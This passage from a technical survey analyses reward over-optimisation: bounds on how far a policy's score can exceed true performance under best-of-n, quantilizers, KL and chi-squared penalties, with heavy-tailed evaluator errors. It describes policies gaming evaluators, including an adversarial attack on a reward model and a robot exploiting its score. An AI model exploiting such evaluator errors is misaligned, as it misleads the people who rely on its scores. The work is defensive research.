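| KL divergence | 1.61 | $0.02+2\times0.90$ | 1.82 |

The first three bounds are exact because the example has only two kinds of output, and all of the error is on the kind that became more common. In more varied cases, the bounds are usually too high.

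The KL row uses Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\text{TV}}\le\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, which bounds total variation using the KL divergence. Here the bound is 0.90, while the actual total variation is 0.49. The inequality has to hold for every pair of distributions, and pairs with the same divergence can have different total variations. For example, a policy that always gives an answer which the starting model gave 20% of the time also has a divergence of 1.61, but its total variation is 0.80.

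The bound from Pinsker's inequality gets looser the rarer the bad output is to begin with. If the output's probability starts at one in a million and rises to 50%, the gap is still 1.0 and the first three bounds still give 1.0. But the KL divergence rises to 6.2, so Pinsker's inequality limits the gap only to 3.5, which is useless when no error exceeds 2. The divergence grows with the logarithm of the rarity, even though the amount of probability moved barely changes. Also, only the small first term in the calculation uses the fact that the evaluator is almost always right on reference outputs.

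The inequality is uninformative for any divergence above 2, because total variation can't exceed 1. By the usual formula, best-of-n sampling passes a divergence of 2 at about $n=20$, and Gao and colleagues went far beyond that.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) applies the same inequality to the true reward. If true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, true performance can rise by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. In the example with ordinary, good and flawed answers, this limit is 0.55 for best-of-8, and the actual rise was 0.14.

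### Optimisers with a built-in limit

For some optimisers the coverage bound takes one line, with no need to measure the policy. Best-of-n makes no output more than $n$ times as likely as before, so

$$L(\pi^{(n)})-J(\pi^{(n)})\le n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f].$$

In the three-answer example, the average error at the start is 0.01, so the bound is 0.08 for best-of-8, 0.16 for best-of-16 and 1.00 for best-of-100. The true gaps are 0.077, 0.149 and 0.634. The bound is nearly exact until the number of samples is large enough that they often include more than one flawed answer.

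Jessica Taylor designed an optimiser, called a quantilizer, around this kind of limit. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's then employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes it as choosing at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution, ranked by expected score. The trusted distribution might consist of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. If $q$ is 10%, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and if $q$ is 1%, it is at most 100 times.

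*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the short proof. An output above the cut-off has its reference probability divided by $q$, and an output below it has probability zero. The output at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is at most its own reference probability divided by $q$. No output's probability therefore grows by more than a factor of $1/q$, and neither does the average of any non-negative harm, even if the score doesn't reflect that harm. With $q=1/8$ in the three-answer example, flawed answers make up 8% of the output. The gap is 0.08, which equals the bound, and true performance is 0.736, slightly better than the 0.721 of best-of-8.

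Quantilizers are also the best choice under a pessimistic assumption. Suppose an adversary chooses where the evaluator's errors fall, but the evaluator can never underrate an output and can overrate by at most $k$ on average on the reference distribution. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the error on the output whose probability has grown by the largest factor, which makes the policy's true performance $k\,C_{\max}$ lower than its score. Among the policies that keep every ratio at or below $1/q$, the quantilizer has the highest score, so it also has the highest guaranteed true performance, $L-k/q$.

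Carey's guarantee depends on the condition about underrating, and falls by a further $c(1-q)/q$ if the evaluator can underrate outputs by up to $c$. For example, with $q=0.1$, an evaluator could overrate the top tenth of outputs by 0.9 and underrate the rest by 0.1. Its signed errors would average zero on the reference distribution, but the quantilizer's gap would be 0.9. The derivation above avoids this problem by averaging the absolute error. Carey proves that without any limit on underrating, a bound on the signed average gives no guarantee for any policy except the reference distribution itself.

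Carey also trained quantilizers on recorded human play in three control tasks whose score differed from the true goal. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved better true performance. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task that met the theorem's condition. The theorem describes an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's were neural networks trained to approximate one from a few hundred to a few thousand recordings.

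MIRI lists repeated decisions among the cases quantilizers handle badly. If a system quantilizes ten decisions in a row with $q=0.1$, a particular chain of ten choices can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The tenfold limit still holds for the harm of each decision alone, but not for harm that arises only from the whole chain.

There is a softer version of best-of-n that draws $n$ outputs and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta\hat r}$. For scores between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the formulas of Aminian and colleagues imply that no output becomes more than

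$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\beta R_{\max}}}$$

times likelier. With $n=100$, $\beta=2$ and scores between 0 and 1, the limit is 6.9 instead of 100. As $n$ grows it approaches $e^{\beta R_{\max}}$, the limit for training with a KL penalty.

### From the gap to regret

The regret against a rival $\pi^*$ is, as before, the shortfall in score $L(\pi^*)-L(\pi)$ plus the policy's own gap minus the rival's. The Cauchy–Schwarz step limits the size of both gaps. With $\varepsilon$ for the evaluator's root mean squared error on the reference distribution,

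$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le\big(\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}+\sqrt{C(\pi)}\big)\,\varepsilon+L(\pi^*)-L(\pi).$$

The shortfall in score depends on the optimiser. For a policy that exactly maximises the score minus a KL penalty, the shortfall is at most $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})/\beta$, because otherwise $\pi^*$ would achieve a higher value of the penalised objective.

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that once $n\ge C_{\max}(\pi^*)$, the regret is at most a constant times

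$$R_{\max}\,e^{-n/C_{\max}(\pi^*)}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first part is the risk that $n$ draws contain nothing as good as the rival's outputs, and it shrinks quickly towards zero as $n$ grows. The second part is the regret from over-optimisation. It follows from the ratio limit, because the average ratio can't exceed the largest, so $C(\pi^{(n)})\le n$. The paper also constructs cases in which the regret does grow like $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors, so this growth isn't an artefact of the proof.

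Average coverage of the rival is a weaker assumption, and it gives a weaker guarantee for best-of-n. The first part of the bound then shrinks only like $1/n$, and with the best choice of $n$ the regret bound scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is 0.046 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues show that no choice of $n$ can improve on this rate in the worst case.

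All these bounds include the rival's coverage, and an example shows why they must. Suppose a starting model gives a thousand answers equally often. One answer is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, but the evaluator scores them all 0. The mean squared error is only 0.001, and no policy has a positive gap because the evaluator never overrates an answer. But an optimiser with only the scores to go on can do no better than guess, so its regret against a rival that always gives the valuable answer averages 0.999. That rival has a coverage of 1,000, and the square root of coverage times error is $\sqrt{1000\times0.001}=1$, just above the average regret.

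Huang and colleagues turn this into a general result. For any method of choosing outputs and any coverage level $C$ of at least 16 that the starting model allows, there is a true objective, an evaluator and a rival within those limits for which the regret is at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. More computation can't overcome this bound, because the evaluator lacks the necessary information.

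Aminian and colleagues compare against the best possible policy, and their bounds contain two coverage terms, one for the outputs that the evaluator ranks highest and one for the outputs that are truly best. For plain best-of-n, they multiply these terms by the largest error on any output. Coverage is then hardly needed, because a perfect maximiser loses at most $2\delta$ of true performance if the evaluator is never wrong by more than $\delta$. Their bound for the softer version is more informative because it uses a weighted average of the squared error, which lies between the mean and the maximum.

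Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound of a different shape for training with a KL penalty. They count the penalty as part of performance, and their regret is at most

$$\frac\beta2\times(\text{largest coverage ratio})\times\text{Var}(\hat r-r^*).$$

The bound uses the variance of the errors because adding a constant to every score leaves the trained policy unchanged. The ratio accounts for every policy on a path between the one trained on the evaluator and the one that training on the true objective would have produced, so here too the data must cover the better policy. In the example with 50% bad outputs, the bound is 4.5 and the regret, by the paper's definition, is 0.85. The bound is more useful for small errors, since halving every error cuts the variance to a quarter.

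### The reward shift lemma

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train language models on people's preferences, adds a complication. The prompts may change as well as the answers. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, handle both changes by working with pairs of a prompt and an answer. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of pairs in the reward model's training data and $D_\pi$ the distribution that the trained policy produces in use. Their reward shift lemma states that

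$$|L(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]}.$$

The proof rewrites the average over $D_\pi$ as a weighted average over $D_{\text{train}}$ and applies Cauchy–Schwarz, this time without first subtracting the mean error. In the example with bad outputs, the result is 1.005 instead of 1.00.

The lemma assumes that every pair the policy can produce has nonzero probability in the training data, and that the chi-squared divergence and the mean squared error are both finite. The error is always finite in their setting because all rewards lie between 0 and 1. But Tang and colleagues point out that it usually can't be measured directly from preference data, since people say which of two answers is better, not how good either one is.

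The first square root, which multiplies the evaluator's error, is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for answers. If medical questions make up 5% of the training prompts but half of the prompts in use, the factor for prompts is 2.3. If the system also uses best-of-8, the factor for answers is at most $\sqrt8\approx2.8$. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the gap could then be as large as 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor for answers is the largest value over all prompts, so one prompt on which the policy has changed greatly can determine it.

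A long training run can make the lemma's bound too loose to be informative. By Jensen's inequality, $1+\chi^2$ is at least $e^{D_{\text{KL}}}$, so at a KL divergence of 10 the bound multiplies the evaluator's root mean squared error by at least $e^{10/2}=e^5\approx148$. For rewards between 0 and 1, that error would have to be below 0.007 for the bound to be informative. Using more test prompts shrinks the separate sampling error term in Tang and colleagues' full theorem but does not change the reward shift term.

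### When the premises fail

If the policy can produce an output with zero reference probability, the largest coverage ratio, the chi-squared divergence and the KL divergence are all infinite. The total variation bound still holds, but only by assuming the largest possible error on whatever probability has moved. The evaluator could give such an output any score without changing its error on known data. Carey shows that the worst-case loss is then unlimited if the evaluator's errors can be arbitrarily large. When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, any single action has zero reference probability, so an optimiser that picks one action by maximising a weighted sum of score and similarity to demonstrations has no guarantee.

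Best-of-n, quantilizers and the ideal KL-penalised policy produce only outputs that the starting model can produce. But the evaluator's training data may come from another source, such as an older model, and the bound depends on the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under that source. Language models normally give every sequence of tokens some probability, so these ratios are finite, but they can still be large. If developers cut off the least likely tokens when they generated the training data, some outputs have zero probability under the source, and the ratio can be infinite.

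Average error is also a poor guide to how concentrated the errors are. An evaluator that is wrong by 0.02 on every output has the same average error as one that is wrong by 2 on 1% of outputs. With a largest ratio of 50, the coverage bound allows a gap of 1.0 for both, although the first evaluator's gap can never exceed 0.02. The chi-squared form distinguishes them because the first evaluator's error has a standard deviation of zero, so its bound does not grow with distance from the training data.

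That advantage depends on knowing the standard deviation, and a concentrated error is easy to miss in a sample. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a general version of their example in which many different bad outputs share a small total probability. If that probability is 0.1%, a test of 500 typical outputs has a 61% chance of including no bad ones. The measured error would then be zero, and so would every bound that multiplies it by a ratio or a divergence. But with the same scores as before, an optimisation pressure of $\beta=6.9$ would make half of the policy's outputs bad, and the true gap would be 1.0.

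## Why a KL limit can fail when errors have heavy tails

A limit on KL divergence bounds the gap between score and true performance only if very large errors are rare enough. An evaluator's errors have heavy tails when the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. With such errors, a policy can stay arbitrarily close to the reference distribution in KL and still reach an arbitrarily high score while its true performance barely changes. Most reward models that researchers have measured look light-tailed, so this failure is better established in theory than in practice.

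### Why KL became the standard penalty

KL divergence is easy to estimate from a language model's token probabilities by averaging the log-ratio over sampled answers. Chi-squared divergence is much harder to estimate because it requires averaging the ratio itself, and a few answers with very large ratios can dominate the average. For example, if the current model makes each token of a 500-token answer 2% more likely, the log-ratio is only about 10, but the ratio is about 20,000. The KL penalty also has the closed-form solution $\pi_\beta$, which several training methods rely on.

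A KL limit does control the gap when errors are light-tailed. Let $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r^*(y)$ be the signed error. For any $\lambda>0$, a standard inequality (the Donsker–Varadhan formula) gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\le\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\lambda e}]}{\lambda}.$$

If the errors on the reference distribution are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best choice of $\lambda$ limits the gap to $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$. At a divergence of 8, where Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound, the gap is at most four standard deviations. With heavy-tailed errors, the average of $e^{\lambda e}$ is infinite for every $\lambda>0$, so no choice of $\lambda$ gives a finite bound.

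Even without heavy tails, a KL limit constrains rare outputs only weakly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that such a limit guarantees a small probability of exploiting the evaluator only if the limit and the starting probability are both small. If the starting model produces exploiting outputs 1% of the time, a KL limit of 0.1 allows that share to rise to about 8%. If the starting share is one in a million, the same limit allows it to rise to 1.2%, about 12,000 times its starting value.

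### A high score for almost no KL

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy tails make KL limits useless for bounding the score. An example shows how. Suppose all true values lie between 0 and 1, and the evaluator's error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t\ge1$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. Now let a policy produce those outputs 1% of the time, and take the probability evenly from everything else. If $q$ is the old probability of the chosen outputs and $p$ the new one, the divergence is

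$$D_{\text{KL}}=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\approx0.01\times\log10^7-0.01\approx0.15.$$

The score rises by at least $0.01\times1{,}000=10$. The actual rise is about 15, because errors above 1,000 average 1,500 under this distribution. Choosing rarer outputs with larger errors raises the score further and lowers the divergence:

| Probability moved | To errors above | Rise in score | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest possible change in true performance |
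|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 | $10^5$ | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 150 | 0.003 | $10^{10}$ | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000,000 | 1,500 | 0.00005 | $10^{15}$ | 0.000001 |

The same calculation works for any distribution of errors. To raise the score by about $c$, a policy can move probability $c/t$ to outputs with errors above $t$. If those outputs originally had probability $q(t)$, the resulting KL divergence is at most $\frac ct\log\frac1{q(t)}$. For $q(t)=t^{-3}$ this is $3c\log t/t$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows. For $q(t)=e^{-t}$ it stays at $c$, and for normal errors it grows roughly like $ct/2$, so in these two cases targeting larger errors does not reduce the KL divergence needed.

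Chi-squared divergence rises down the table because it depends on $p^2/q$, and $q$ shrinks much faster than $p^2$. The errors in the example have a standard deviation of 0.87, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, a chi-squared limit of 1 would stop the average error from rising by more than 0.87. This bound requires the errors to have finite variance. If errors exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-1.5}$, their mean is finite but their variance is not, and a policy can raise its score even as its chi-squared divergence approaches zero, as it can with KL divergence.

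Best-of-n sampling can't concentrate probability in this way, because it makes no output more than $n$ times likelier. It would need an $n$ of about ten million to select outputs with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and the divergence would then be about 15 instead of 0.15.

### When a KL limit works and when it fails

The general theorem needs only that the scores of the starting model's outputs are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean. Then, for any target $M$ and any limit $\epsilon>0$, some policy has an average score above $M$ and a divergence below $\epsilon$. Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models, where each step appends a token and the score depends only on the finished text. If true value is light-tailed, the most its average can rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does, so almost all of the extra score is error. The paper calls this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart",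 after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing, though the policy may be no worse than the starting model.

The positive result, that true performance grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed, requires stronger conditions. The score must be the true value plus an independent error, both must be light-tailed, and the true value must have no upper limit. Independence helps because the factor $e^{\beta\hat r}$ in the reweighting formula splits into $e^{\beta r^*}$ and $e^{\beta e}$, and the second factor cancels from the average true value. If the averages are finite, true performance is the same as if the evaluator had made no errors. With heavy-tailed errors, the normalising constant $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta>0$, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

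A KL limit can fail even with light-tailed errors if the errors depend on the true value, and even if the evaluator is unbiased at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues consider true values with a standard normal distribution and an evaluator that is exact except when the true value lies between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that range, so their average true value never gets far above 1, however high the score. They suggest that similar dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall with reward models that were probably light-tailed.

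Heavy-tailed errors can also cause optimisers that use no KL penalty to fail. A quantilizer, for example, keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the kept outputs approaches the starting model's average as the threshold rises, because nearly every output above a very high threshold got there through a huge error.

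These theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. An optimiser that learns from its own samples will almost never draw an output with probability $10^{-18}$ unless earlier updates have made it more likely. Kwa and colleagues agree that the result depends on how training proceeds, but they expect trouble when developers fix the divergence at a target value. Exploiting the evaluator and improving the answers then draw on the same KL budget. Once enormous scores are possible, making a rare exploit more severe raises the expected score more than improving the ordinary answers does.

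### Light tails and bounded scores

Kwa and colleagues checked two real reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which is a more realistic starting model than one that produces random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous as to whether they had heavy tails.

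Sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above an average Llama text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain 0.026 in score, far less for its divergence than in the heavy-tailed example. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

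Bounding both the score and the true value rules out heavy-tailed errors. If both lie between 0 and 1, as they do for many rubric-based judges, no error exceeds 1, and moving 0.01% of the probability can widen the gap by at most 0.0001. Kwa and colleagues accept that a bounded or light-tailed evaluator prevents the catastrophic case. But capping a score can introduce new errors. They give the example of a stock-trading system, whose true profits are heavy-tailed. If developers capped its reward, a ruinous loss would be penalised no more than a large one.

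Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of heavy tails in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the answers but makes extreme scores enormous. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the altered scores and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. The score from the stronger model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family that includes $\log(1+\chi^2)$.

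The comparison gave both kinds of penalty the same weight, but the Rényi divergences it used are never smaller than KL. The Rényi runs therefore also had a stronger penalty, which could account for part of the difference. In a second experiment, which bears more directly on real evaluators, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by sending it token numbers directly, without requiring readable text. Under a KL penalty, the attack produced scores with an unusually heavy upper tail, although nobody had altered the reward model. Tails measured on ordinary text may therefore understate the errors that an optimiser can find.

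### Chi-squared preference optimisation

The second objection to KL applies even when rewards are bounded. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies training on a fixed set of human comparisons, with true rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The goal is a policy that does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. A chi-squared penalty can guarantee this, but a KL penalty in general can't.

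The core of the argument is short. As before, let $C(\pi)=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and let $\varepsilon$ be the evaluator's root mean squared error on the reference distribution, so that no policy's gap exceeds $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon$ in size. Suppose $\pi$ maximises $L(\pi)-C(\pi)/\beta$. Its shortfall in score against a rival $\pi^*$ is then at most $(C(\pi^*)-C(\pi))/\beta$. Adding the two gaps gives

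$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le\frac{C(\pi^*)}\beta+\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\,\varepsilon+\left[\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon-\frac{C(\pi)}\beta\right].$$

The bracket is at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/4$ however far the policy has moved, because the penalty grows with $C(\pi)$ and the possible error grows only with its square root. Choosing $\beta=2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}/\varepsilon$ makes the regret at most $2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\,\varepsilon$. This bound does not depend on the trained policy's coverage, and it is within a factor of eight of the earlier lower bound for any method, $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With a KL penalty, the bracket becomes $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon-D_{\text{KL}}/\beta$. Because $C(\pi)$ can be $10^{10}$ when the divergence is 0.003, the penalty no longer cancels the possible error.

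Huang and colleagues turn this into a practical algorithm by changing Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the closed-form solution for the KL penalty to express an output's score as $\frac1\beta\log w$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It then adjusts the policy until these implied scores fit people's choices. Chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO, changes one line of code to replace $\log w$ with $w+\log w$, where the added $w$ corresponds to a chi-squared penalty. χPO keeps the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the rearrangement breaks down.

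The change limits how far the ideal policy can move. For scores between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no output becomes more than $1+\beta R_{\max}$ times as likely as it was, while a KL penalty allows a factor of up to $e^{\beta R_{\max}}$. With $\beta=20$ and $R_{\max}=1$, these limits are 21 and about 485 million.

For $n$ comparisons between answers from the starting model, χPO's regret against $\pi^*$ is at most a constant times

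$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}n},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the method can choose from. The theorem assumes that these include the ideal penalised policy and that their implied scores are bounded. It also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one answer depends only on the difference in true reward. The constant grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$. The best $\beta$ depends on the rival's coverage, which developers don't know, and a choice that ignores it replaces $\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$ with $C(\pi^*)$. For preferences that can run in circles, Huang and colleagues prove that covering a single good policy is not enough for any method.

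An example from the paper shows how χPO differs from DPO. With $n=100$ comparisons, the starting model gives a safe answer worth 0.5 50% of the time, an excellent answer worth 1 0.5% of the time, and a bad answer worth 0 0.5% of the time. Its other answers are also worth 0. The comparisons have a fair chance of including neither of the two rare answers, so the fitted evaluator may have their values swapped. If it does, the ideal KL-penalised policy at $\beta=20$ gives the bad answer 99.5% of the time and has a true performance of 0.002, while the ideal χPO policy gives it 5% of the time and achieves 0.474. A gentler $\beta$ avoids this failure, but the best result with KL is still 0.42, against 0.48 for χPO. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no strength of KL penalty works well.

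Both methods were tested on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline, and the table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Optimisation pressure $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 20 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 20 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 200 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 200 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
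| 200 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At DPO's usual setting, in the first row, the difference is within the noise, but χPO tolerates long training and a badly chosen $\beta$ much better than DPO does. *Correlated Proxies* also favours chi-squared over KL, but applies it to the situations a system reaches as well as its actions.

### KL penalties in current training

Much recent reinforcement learning uses programs to check outputs, such as answers to mathematics problems, and some developers have dropped the KL penalty in this setting. *APO* (2025) reports that a model trained to reason about images and text learned faster without the penalty. Later in training, however, its reasoning declined while the penalised model kept improving, and it did worse on general benchmarks throughout. *CARE-RFT* (2026) likewise found larger gains on a mathematics benchmark without the penalty, but better calibration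 and factual accuracy with it.

*CARE-RFT* argues that KL is too strict, because the penalty on a token grows without limit as its probability under the starting model approaches zero. The same penalty can still be too weak in the heavy-tailed example, because its effect depends on the size of the reward. Making a one-in-a-billion output common adds about 20 units of KL, which outweighs a reward of 1 for success but is negligible against a reward of 1,000 from an error.

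The KL penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the theory. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared common implementations. Subtracting the sampled log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Putting the log-ratio directly into the training loss gives an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, puts a different estimate in the loss. It trains stably, but in effect penalises a different divergence, which averages over the starting model's choices at each token.

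With a penalty weight of 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored an average of 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on other sciences using the correct version of the penalty than using GRPO's. Weaker penalties gave higher scores with both versions. But when Shah and colleagues trained on samples from out-of-date copies of the model, as large training runs often do to save time, the penalty stabilised runs that were unstable without it.

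Developers often also clip the sampled log-ratio so that a few extreme outputs don't destabilise training. Tang and colleagues prove that clipping reduces sampling noise but changes the objective in a way that more data can't correct. Clipping also weakens the penalty where heavy tails matter most. In the second row of the heavy-tailed table, each exploiting output has a log-ratio of about 32, so clipping at 10 would remove more than two thirds of its penalty.

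*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty through long training runs but periodically resets the reference policy to a recent version of the model, because otherwise the penalty eventually dominates and updates stall. After a reset, the model can be far from where it began even if its divergence from the reference is small. For a learned evaluator, the bounds would still depend on the total distance from the data people checked it on.

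Results with programmatic checkers are weak evidence about whether it is safe to drop the KL penalty with a learned evaluator. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), models trained to raise measures of their own certainty eventually collapsed, and a KL penalty delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. After the researchers retrained the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, policies did better without the penalty.

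## Evaluators that cannot change quickly: the Lipschitz bound

If the evaluator's score and the true objective both change little between similar outputs, so does the evaluator's error. The error can then be bounded even on outputs that the reference distribution never produces, where bounds based on probability ratios are infinite. Mou and colleagues built an advertising system, AIGB-Pearl, around such a bound. Its constraints raised sales in live tests, but the constants they measured make the bound too large to guarantee anything.

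### Reaching outputs that the data lack

Suppose engineers have tested an evaluator on machine parts between 10 and 20 centimetres long, and found that its error never exceeds 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. An optimiser then proposes a part of 21 centimetres. No tested part had that length, so the coverage ratio, the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence are all infinite. But if true quality changes by at most 0.03 per centimetre and the evaluator's score by at most 0.05, the extra centimetre can add at most 0.08 to the error, which is then at most 0.10. For a part of 30 centimetres, the bound rises to 0.82, which is too loose to be useful on this scale.

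In general, let $\hat K$ and $K^*$ be the Lipschitz constants of the evaluator and the true objective, and let $d$ be the distance between outputs. For any output $y$ and any tested output $y_0$,

$$|\hat r(y)-r^*(y)|\le|\hat r(y_0)-r^*(y_0)|+(\hat K+K^*)\,d(y,y_0).$$

We can average this over the transport plan that moves probability from the reference distribution to the policy with the smallest average distance. This gives the Wasserstein bound derived earlier, in which the term $(\hat K+K^*)\,W_1(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ accounts for the move.

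Developers can lower the evaluator's Lipschitz constant by training a smoother evaluator, but they cannot change $K^*$, the constant of the true objective. Making the evaluator much smoother than the true objective also increases its error on known data.

Assuming that a Lipschitz constant exists is much easier than showing that it is small. *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the assumption easy to satisfy, because developers usually use neural networks or linear models. Ordinary networks have a finite constant, but if each of ten layers can stretch distances threefold, the simplest estimate for the whole network is $3^{10}\approx59{,}000$. The same caution applies to unfamiliar tasks as to unfamiliar outputs. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a policy's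 performance on a new task differs from its performance on a training task by at most a constant times the distance between the tasks in a learned space, but the proof assumes the constant.

### How AIGB-Pearl plans a day's spending

Online shops auction each impression, which is an opportunity to show an advertisement. Mou and colleagues study auctions in which an advertiser wins by bidding at least the market price and pays that price. The best bid for an impression is its value to the advertiser times a factor that is the same for all impressions. Nobody knows the right factor in advance, so the system adjusts it every 15 minutes, or $T=96$ times a day.

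A plan $\tau$ lists the share of the daily budget to spend in each of the 96 steps. Its true quality $r^*(\tau)$ is the total value of the impressions won, divided by the budget. The planner, a neural network policy $\pi(\tau\mid q)$, takes a target quality $q$ and generates a plan one step at a time. A separate controller turns the plan into bids.

The earlier system, DiffBid, only learns to imitate logged plans of each quality. In use, it receives a target slightly above the best quality $q_{\max}$ in the logs, but nothing in its training checks whether the resulting plan is good. AIGB-Pearl adds an evaluator $\hat r$, which for the live tests was trained on 200,000 logged plans from 10,000 advertisers. The planner then trains to raise the evaluator's score for the plans it produces at the target $q^*=(1+s)\,q_{\max}$, where the stretch $s$ is 5%.

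### From smooth auctions to a bound on the gap

The first theorem says that true quality is smooth. Take two plans for the same step of the same day. The one with the higher bidding factor wins every impression that the other wins, plus some extra ones, and the additional spending is the sum of their prices. If no impression returns more than $R_m$ times its price, the extra value is at most $R_m$ times the extra spending. With $c_t$ for the share of the budget spent in step $t$, adding up the steps gives

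$$|r^*(\tau_1)-r^*(\tau_2)|\le R_m\sum_t|c_{1,t}-c_{2,t}|\le\sqrt T\,R_m\,\|\tau_1-\tau_2\|,$$

where $\|\tau_1-\tau_2\|$ is the square root of the summed squared differences. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Its factor $\sqrt T$, about 9.8 here, comes only from the choice of distance. If distance were the plain sum of absolute differences, the constant would be $R_m$.

The second theorem bounds the gap. Let $\delta_D$ be the evaluator's average absolute error on the logs, let the evaluator's Lipschitz constant be $k\sqrt T\,R_m$, and let $D(\cdot\mid q)$ be the distribution of logged plans with quality $q$. Then

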